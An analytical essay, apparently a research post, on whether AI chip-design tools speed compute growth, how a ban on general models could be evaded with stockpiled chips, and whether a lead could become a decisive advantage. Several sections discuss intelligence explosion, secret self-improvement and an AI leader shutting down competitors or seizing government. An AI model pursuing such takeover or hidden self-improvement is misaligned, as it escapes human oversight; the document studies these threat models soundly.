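A tool that made chips 10% better for the same money would match almost three months of the chip industry's progress, but only about three weeks of growth in training compute. Most of that growth comes from buying more chips and training for longer.

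Neither source of growth can continue at this pace forever. Epoch AI attributes about a third of past growth to longer training runs, and expects runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been taking a larger share of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that they had 15–20% at the end of 2025. If their compute kept growing a third faster than the world's, they would have about 80% within five years, and after that their compute could grow only slightly faster than the world's. Slower growth makes a better chip more valuable. If training compute only doubled each year, a 10% gain from a better chip would equal 50 days of growth.

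These figures measure compute, and capability also depends on algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, and estimates that the score rises by 0.168 × ln(F) when training compute grows by a factor F. With 10% more compute, the score rises by 0.016, about 3% of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The best models had been improving by 0.55 a year, so the gain equals about 11 days of progress at that rate.

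That is half the earlier 22 days because algorithms improve while compute grows. Fivefold annual growth in compute would add 0.168 × ln(5), or 0.27, to the score each year, and Ho and colleagues attribute about 0.30 a year to better algorithms. Their figure of 0.168 is very uncertain. It averages the values for three families of Meta's Llama models, which range from 0.12 to 0.20 and give 8 to 13 days.

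A different measure gives a similar result. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the length of software tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time people need to do the task. With 10% more training compute, this length rises by about 4.4%, for example from ten hours to 10 hours 26 minutes. At the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025, it grew by that much every 13 days.

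More compute also lets researchers run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues' figures for OpenAI imply that this would eventually raise the 4.4% to about 6%, even without extra staff. They estimated the effect of training compute from only two model families, and the effect seemed to weaken for the largest models in them.

The 1.6% gain estimated for AlphaChip's shorter wires would raise Ho and colleagues' score by less than two days of progress at the frontier.

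### Training chips and inference chips

Jalapeño is only an inference chip, but it can free compute for research and training by taking over work from chips that also train models. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half for serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If OpenAI has 100 units of compute, split evenly, and new inference chips take over a tenth of the serving, it can move five units to research and training, increasing that half by 10%.

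Extra computing power doesn't turn into general capability if the new chips are all used to serve users, and demand has been strong. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting a graphics processor had risen by about 30% in 2026.

Inference is also part of making a model. In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts many problems, and the developer then trains it on the results. Producing the attempts is inference, so Jalapeño could do it while other chips update the model, as long as all the chips run nearly identical versions of it. AI agents that write research code also need only inference, though their experiments may need training chips.

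The number of arithmetic operations a chip can perform can be a misleading measure for inference, which also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding from November that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A chip improvement can therefore be worth much more, or much less, to a company running agents than to one training a model.

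### Software tied to one maker

Compute is less interchangeable if a company's programs run on only one maker's chips. Many AI developers have years of code written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving it to another chip used to take specialists a long time. When moving code is that slow, a better chip from another company is of little use to them. Anthropic avoids this dependence by using Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's processors.

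AI that writes kernels makes it easier to move from Nvidia's chips to others. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI had no kernel for the type of attention in DeepSeek's models until it began testing them on the Jalapeño chip. Codex wrote one without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers. OpenAI also used Codex to get the chip to run a fluid simulation and the 1993 video game Doom, at 36 frames a second. SemiAnalysis concludes that Nvidia's software advantage is "potentially dead". That goes further than the evidence, because large training runs need much more software than a few kernels, but switching is clearly getting easier.

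### A gain in the wrong place

A chip improvement adds compute only if it eases whatever is in shortest supply. Let W, P, M and E be the available wafers, packaging capacity, memory and electricity, and let w, p, m and e be the amounts that each chip needs. The number of chips that can run is

N = min(W/w, P/p, M/m, E/e)

Suppose there are enough wafers for 1.3 million chips, packaging for 1.2 million, memory for 1 million and electricity for 1.1 million. Memory then limits the number of chips that can run to 1 million. If a layout tool shrinks each chip by 10%, there are enough wafers for 1.44 million chips, but the total stays at 1 million. If a new design needs 20% less memory, there is enough memory for 1.25 million chips, but electricity then limits the total to 1.1 million, a gain of 10%.

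The main shortage in AI chip production has shifted over the past two years. Epoch AI identifies advanced packaging as the first major bottleneck, from late 2024 to early 2025. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* argues that the limit shifted to high-bandwidth memory in the first half of 2026, as TSMC expanded its packaging. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that packaging was still scarce in the third quarter, as were TSMC's most advanced wafers. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* reports that Broadcom has also named optical components and circuit boards as limits.

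TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in June that customers wanted more than the company could supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). But a chip manufacturer and its customers can face different shortages. OpenAI is limited mainly by data-centre power, so a chip layout that saves power is worth more to it than one that saves silicon.

An improvement that doesn't ease the current shortage can still be useful. It lowers the cost of each chip, and it starts to add compute if the shortage moves to what it improved. Designers can also use the saved area for more circuits, as OpenAI did on Jalapeño, though those circuits sit idle if memory is too slow to supply them with data. The loop gain depends on how often improvements ease the current shortage, and a tool that improves only one property of a chip will often fail to do so.

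### Who ends up with the compute

The company that makes a chip design tool may not own a data centre. When Synopsys sells a better tool, the extra compute goes to whoever buys or rents the resulting chips. Synopsys receives only licence fees, and to spend them on compute it would have to compete with much richer companies. The start-up Ricursive has raised $335 million, about 2% of the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025.

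Leading AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic own little hardware and rent most of their compute from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Renting makes compute more fungible, because one developer can take over chips that another was using without anyone shipping them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre that its rival xAI had built, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. xAI's skill at building data centres quickly thus gave Anthropic more compute for its own models.

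Renting also weakens the link between designing a good chip and leading in AI. A cloud company with better chips can keep them for its own models or rent them to the highest bidder. Google does both, and Epoch AI says about half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Gemini.

### The stockpile problem

The same chips can train both narrow and general models, which creates a difficulty for rules that permit only narrow AI. Suppose governments banned general models but let chips keep improving. Companies would go on buying chips for permitted work, and anyone who later broke the ban could use those chips to train a general model. The longer the ban lasted, the more compute the violator would start with.

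At the current 1.49-fold yearly improvement, a fixed budget would buy 7.3 times as much computing power after five years. A forbidden training run that took 100 days at the start of the ban would then take 14 days, giving inspectors much less time to notice it. If the world's stock of AI compute also kept tripling each year, as it did in 2025, it would be 243 times larger after those five years.

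Ho and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of the resulting gain in capability. A violator's model would score 0.33 higher than one trained at the start of the ban if it used 7.3 times the compute, and 0.92 higher if it used 243 times. Five years of ordinary progress at 0.55 a year would have added 2.75. The violator could therefore recover between about an eighth and a third of the progress the ban had prevented, in a single training run and without better algorithms.

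The larger figure is probably too high, because general models drive much of the demand for chips and a ban would reduce that demand, though not eliminate it. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to uses such as recommending posts and videos, generating images, biology and robotics, many of which would presumably stay legal. Narrow chip-design tools would also be legal and would make the stockpile grow faster.

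The problem makes a ban on general models alone harder to enforce and more dangerous to break each year. Such a ban is still no worse than having no rule, since without it developers would use the new compute for general models straight away.

### Counting chips

A defender of the ban can answer that governments can count and control compute. AI chips come from a small number of factories, and gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build. An inspector who tracks the chips also doesn't need to know in advance what kind of forbidden model someone will train.

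Outsiders already do some of this counting. Epoch AI estimates developers' compute from power disclosures, financial filings and its own analysis of large data centres. It has estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. It also works out how many wafers and how much packaging and memory each company's chips use, which could help inspectors notice chips missing from a company's records. One US rule already depends on such figures. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China, a company must show that the sale won't reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers.

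Counting from outside is too imprecise to catch a single violator, however. The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can carry out roughly 10¹⁵ a second. If it achieved 40% of that in practice, a 100-day run of the same size would need

5 × 10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000 chips

An inspector would need to detect an amount of computing power equal to less than 1% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind alone ranges from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, a range ten times as wide as that amount.

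Enforcement would therefore need registers of individual chips and access to data centres. Even inside a data centre, a power meter shows that chips are busy but not what they are computing, so inspectors would have to examine the software or its records, at least for large groups of connected chips. Many narrow tools, including AlphaChip, would fall well below any sensible size limit. Recommendation systems and large scientific models would be harder to separate from general-purpose systems.

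The limits would also have to tighten over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is a sixfold reduction each year, with a range from no change to 50-fold. At the sixfold rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations could achieve after two years what would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁷ at the start. A ban on general models should slow that progress, but research on permitted systems could still produce algorithms that work for general ones.

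A cap on the size of each training run would not stop the stockpile from growing, because companies could keep buying chips and use them for smaller runs. A cap on how many chips one owner can connect would limit what a violator could do quickly. The draft treaty's restrictions on designing and making better AI chips would slow the stockpile's growth directly, but they would also deny better chips to the medical and scientific work that the treaty is meant to allow.

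## Whether a lead in one field becomes a lead in all

Better chips give their owner more compute, which can train models for any purpose. A company with the best chip-design tool might therefore end up ahead in every field. Its lead might even grow into a decisive strategic advantage, which Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines as technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. The argument has five premises:

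1. The tool is better than anything rivals can use.
2. The advantage stays private.
3. The extra compute improves the next tool enough for the gains to keep growing.
4. The compute also makes its owner more capable in every other field.
5. Rivals do not catch up before the lead becomes decisive.

If the five premises were independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be about 17%. But some of them make others more likely. If each gain leads to a larger one, the owner doesn't need to keep its secret for as long, and rivals have less time to catch up. People who expect a single winner rely heavily on this effect.

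### From a small edge to a growing one

The edge is small in most measured cases. AlphaChip may do worse than a placer that any chipmaker can license, and the gains estimated for AlphaEvolve and DeepMind's cooling system are each below 2%. Jalapeño has a larger lead, but AI accounts for only part of it. Nobody has gained any compute from GNoME's crystals yet.

A 1% edge could still be enough if the gains kept growing. Whether they would is the central question in the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's work on how an AI might improve itself. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) compares self-improvement to the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron produced an average of k new neutrons, and at k = 1.0006 the reaction doubled every two minutes.

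The reaction grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

In AI, feedback comes faster from software than from new chips. Yudkowsky's "intelligence explosion" is the case where k is well above 1 for improvements that don't need new chip factories. He also describes a "fizzle", with k below 1, and a "combustion", with k just above 1, in which AI gradually speeds up the whole economy.

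The argument that progress would fizzle out is that many problems need exponentially more computing for each further step. Yudkowsky answers that evolution did not need exponentially more time for each advance towards human intelligence. He adds that people have made all their inventions with the same brains, while an AI could also improve the system that does the inventing.

He thinks an explosion could start with a fairly narrow AI, one very good at computer science but poor at, say, manipulating people. But it would take much more than an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Such a compiler can speed up its own code once, but the faster version makes the same improvements, so running it again gains almost nothing. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel is similarly limited, because the small saving in training time would barely make Gemini better at writing kernels.

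Bostrom describes the same process with a formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose an AI does all the work of improving itself, so that its optimisation power grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the AI improves by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance falls, growth is faster than exponential.

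Bostrom emphasizes the "crossover", the point after which a system's own work accounts for most of its improvement. AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve are far from it, because engineers choose their problems and build most of what they run on. Bostrom also argues that an AI good enough at improving AI could use that skill to acquire the ones it lacks. On his account, a lead in AI research is the one most likely to become a lead in every field, but placing memory blocks on a chip, as AlphaChip does, is a very small part of that research.

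### Hanson's imaginary toolmaker

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated these ideas on a blog in 2008 and published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for a sudden jump in one AI's abilities. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, quotes Yudkowsky as expecting the jump to take weeks or hours, not years.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements secret. It plans to enter the market only when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

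The nearest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help a team build better tools for building tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Despite this head start, the team never became unusually productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argues that a useful tool depends on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, so a company that keeps its tools secret would miss most of them.

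Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because his tools did too little to help him invent better ones. A mouse saves its inventor time but doesn't change the inventor's brain. This distinguishes Engelbart's tools from an AI that redesigns itself, but it doesn't support the claim that a lead in chip-design tools would spread to other fields, since those tools also save engineers time and do little to improve themselves.

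Hanson also listed 15 factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. Six clearly apply to AI chips.

| Factor | Effect on the lead | Example from AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Companies need one another's products | Smaller | OpenAI needs Broadcom and TSMC to make its chip |
| Information leaks | Smaller | Richard Ho worked on Google's TPUs before leading OpenAI's hardware work |
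| Shared standards | Smaller | Direct rivals use the same design software |
| Earlier wins help with later ones | Larger | Each new TPU gives AlphaChip more blocks to practise on |
| Unequal resources | Larger | OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 |
| Legal barriers to sharing | Larger | The US restricts exports of some chip-design software to China |

The factors that shrink a lead seem stronger among American companies, at least for commercial tools, which probably reach rivals within two years. The advantages that remain are mostly private data, such as Google's TPU blocks, and greater resources, which have little to do with who owns the best tool.

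The two also disagreed about whether AI systems could share what they learn. Yudkowsky expected their designs to differ so much that it would be easier for each AI to relearn everything from data. Hanson expected designs to converge on shared standards, and argued that AI would need a huge stock of content built by many people. He admired Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that people enter by hand.

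Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right. Language models learn from ordinary text without anyone entering facts one by one, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture. But they need enormous amounts of human writing, and the models are similar enough that methods spread quickly between companies. By 2013 Yudkowsky had moved somewhat towards Hanson's view, partly because sharing algorithms had helped open-source chess programs improve faster.

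### Two firms six months apart

How much a head start is worth depends on the loop gain. Suppose firms A and B have the same loop gain and each make one improvement every six months. The first improvement gives each firm 10% more compute, and A starts six months before B. The table shows their compute just after A's tenth improvement, as a multiple of what each had at the start. The last column shows B's compute if it instead copies each of A's improvements one month later, measured just after it copies the tenth.

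| Loop gain | A | B without copying | A's lead without copying | B with copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 0.1% | 1.27 |
| 1.0 | 2.59 | 2.36 | 10% | 2.59 |
| 1.2 | 9.53 | 6.29 | 52% | 9.53 |

Without copying, B is always one improvement behind, so A's lead equals its latest improvement:

10% × k^(n − 1)

where n is the number of improvements A has made. B never falls more than six months behind. When k is below 1, those six months matter less and less because each improvement is smaller than the last. When k is above 1, they matter more and more.

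Copying gives B as much compute as A for five months out of every six. This protects B for a while. But at k = 1.2, A's twentieth improvement would be about 320%, giving A 4.2 times as much compute as B for the month before B copied it. To prevent a large gap, copying has to speed up along with the growth.

More generally, if capability doubles every d months and a rival is t months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

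2^(t/d)

Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the effective compute used to train leading models was doubling about every three months. At that rate, a firm six months behind has a quarter of the leader's effective compute. They think it conceivable, though far from certain, that effective compute will eventually double about every day. A rival seven days behind would then have less than 1% of the leader's. Yudkowsky also gives seven days as an example of a tiny lead that an intelligence explosion could widen enough for the leader to shut down its competitors.

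### Diffusion and the world's loop

Copying ends A's lead but doesn't slow A down. At a loop gain of 1.2, A reaches 9.53 times its original compute whether or not B copies it. If each starts with one unit, their combined total is 15.8 units without copying and 19.1 with it. Diffusion can therefore remove one company's lead while the worldwide loop continues or even speeds up.

The example assumes that both firms can use an idea without hindering each other. If they compete for a fixed supply of wafers, B's better chips may allow it to take manufacturing capacity from A, which may weaken A's loop. The industry would still have the better design and get more compute from the same wafers.

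Someone who fears that one company will dominate has reason to welcome the spread of AI capabilities, but someone who fears that AI is advancing too fast does not. For example, selling a chip-design tool to every chipmaker makes a single winner less likely but gives the world more compute. Export controls can have the opposite effect, slowing the world's progress a little while lengthening the leader's advantage over the countries they target.

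Yudkowsky compares economies with species to show that followers can catch up more easily when advances spread to them. China could grow faster than Australia because it could import knowledge other countries had already produced. Chimpanzees could not catch up with early humans, because human genes did not spread to them. He warns that people might end up in the chimpanzees' position even if AI systems shared every improvement with one another, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain.

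In the debate, he distinguished three kinds of technology:

- Progress is smooth enough that nobody takes over, even if competitors share nothing.
- Progress is steeper, and one competitor pulls ahead unless they share.
- Progress includes sudden jumps that could let one competitor take over even if they have been sharing.

The two-firm example resembles the first kind when k is below 1, and the second when k is a little above 1. At a much higher k, or with very short rounds, it approaches the third, where Yudkowsky placed AI. Hanson said he had yet to hear a good enough argument for treating AI so differently from earlier technologies. He also worried that talk of a winner-takes-all race could make companies and governments hoard their work because they expected others to. This danger is greatest for the second kind of technology, because whether anyone pulls ahead depends on sharing.

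### Drexler's many services

The argument also assumes that whoever has the most compute will have the most generally capable AI. This is the strongest of the five premises because chips can be switched from one use to another, though a small gain in compute equals only days of ordinary progress. Some fields would also benefit less than others. For example, a materials company with a better model would still have to make its compounds and test them in a factory.

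Eric Drexler, who was then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, questions whether general ability has to belong to one system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he criticises the habit of imagining advanced AI as a single mind that pursues goals. He expects "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each do a particular job. AI research is itself a set of jobs, so developers can automate it bit by bit, and the automated research helps them create more services. In his slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he counts this ability to automate the development of new services as general intelligence.

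Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, points out that this process could lead to an intelligence explosion before anyone builds a single general agent. In Drexler's model, progress can be fast and may be spread over many systems.

In Drexler's account, a chip placer would be one service among many. A company with the best placer would lead in that one job but would still need verification software, a factory and a good language model, probably from other companies. The chip industry already works much like this. But general models have been replacing specialist AI in chip design, so the services may rely on a few large models more than Drexler expected. His account also allows for a single winner, since one company could own most of the services, or the system that creates new ones.

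### Who gains power

Davidson and colleagues argue that the distribution of power depends on which loop drives progress, and that a software loop would concentrate it most. Companies that started with the most AI chips and the best algorithms could improve fastest, and most of those companies are in the United States. If the loop ran far enough, one company could get far ahead of all the others, and its leaders might use AI to seize control of the government.

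Power would be less concentrated if progress also depended on better chip technology, because the leader would need equipment and factories in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A loop that included building new factories would involve even more companies, along with mines, builders and power suppliers. Davidson and colleagues think China and the Gulf states could play a large part, because they can expand their industry quickly and face fewer regulatory barriers.

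Chip-design tools mainly strengthen the chip technology loop, which tends to spread power. The owner of the best design still needs TSMC to manufacture it, and TSMC can raise its prices or give its capacity to another customer.

A chip tool could still influence who wins a software race, because it affects how much compute each company has when the race begins. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that limits on hardware no longer matter if software can sustain an explosion by itself. A company could then win with the chips it already had. But a rival could have matched a small lead in chips by building data centres slightly sooner.

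Davidson and colleagues also describe a "bumpy" scenario, in which software improves about a thousandfold, stalls, and starts improving quickly again only after better chips arrive. The leader would have to wait for the supply chain to deliver those chips, and its rivals might use that time to catch up in software.

### When a lead becomes decisive

Bostrom argues that whether one project gains a decisive lead depends largely on how fast AI goes from human level to superintelligence. If this took minutes, hours or days, the leading project would probably finish before any other had begun. If it took decades, several projects would probably reach superintelligence at about the same time. If it took months or years, either could happen.

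Davidson and colleagues consider the fastest case very unlikely, because developers have limited compute and training a new model takes time. Even under very aggressive assumptions, they note, the transition would take months. This weakens the argument for a sudden victory, but a rival six months behind could still lose a race that lasted only a few months.

A longer race gives other people time to react. In the debate, Yudkowsky said his argument would still hold if the jump took two years. Hanson replied that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

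Secrecy is more plausible for software than for chips. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* argues that self-improvement could be hard to detect in its early stages because it may need few outside resources. With a large chip programme, outsiders might miss the design tool but would probably notice the resulting compute.

A long lead in an important technology may not be decisive either. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, four years before the Soviet Union did. It was the only country with the bomb for those four years and did not gain control of the world, although it also didn't use the bomb to try.

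Hanson measures power by total capacity to get things done and says that taking over the world would require about as much capacity as everyone in it has combined. That is roughly ten billion times one person's capacity, or about 240 successive gains of 10%. A company would start with far more than one person's capacity and might need only to defeat its strongest rivals, so the true gap could be much smaller, but a chip that is 10% better would still close very little of it.

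### The weakest premise

For tools that design chips, find materials or control cooling, the weakest premise is that feedback will keep the gains growing. The loop gains estimated for AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve would have to rise 50- to 100-fold to reach 1. Even perfect secrecy would only protect a lead that stayed small, and rivals could cancel it out by buying more chips, without learning how the tool worked.

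The ranking of the most doubtful premises changes for a general model that does AI research. The software loop is already much stronger and may be close to sustaining itself. If k rises above 1, the most doubtful premises become secrecy and the failure of rivals to catch up, and a delay of a few months could matter far more than it does now. But a company that won this way would have started with a lead in general AI, and its chip-design tools would have supplied only a small part of the compute behind that lead.
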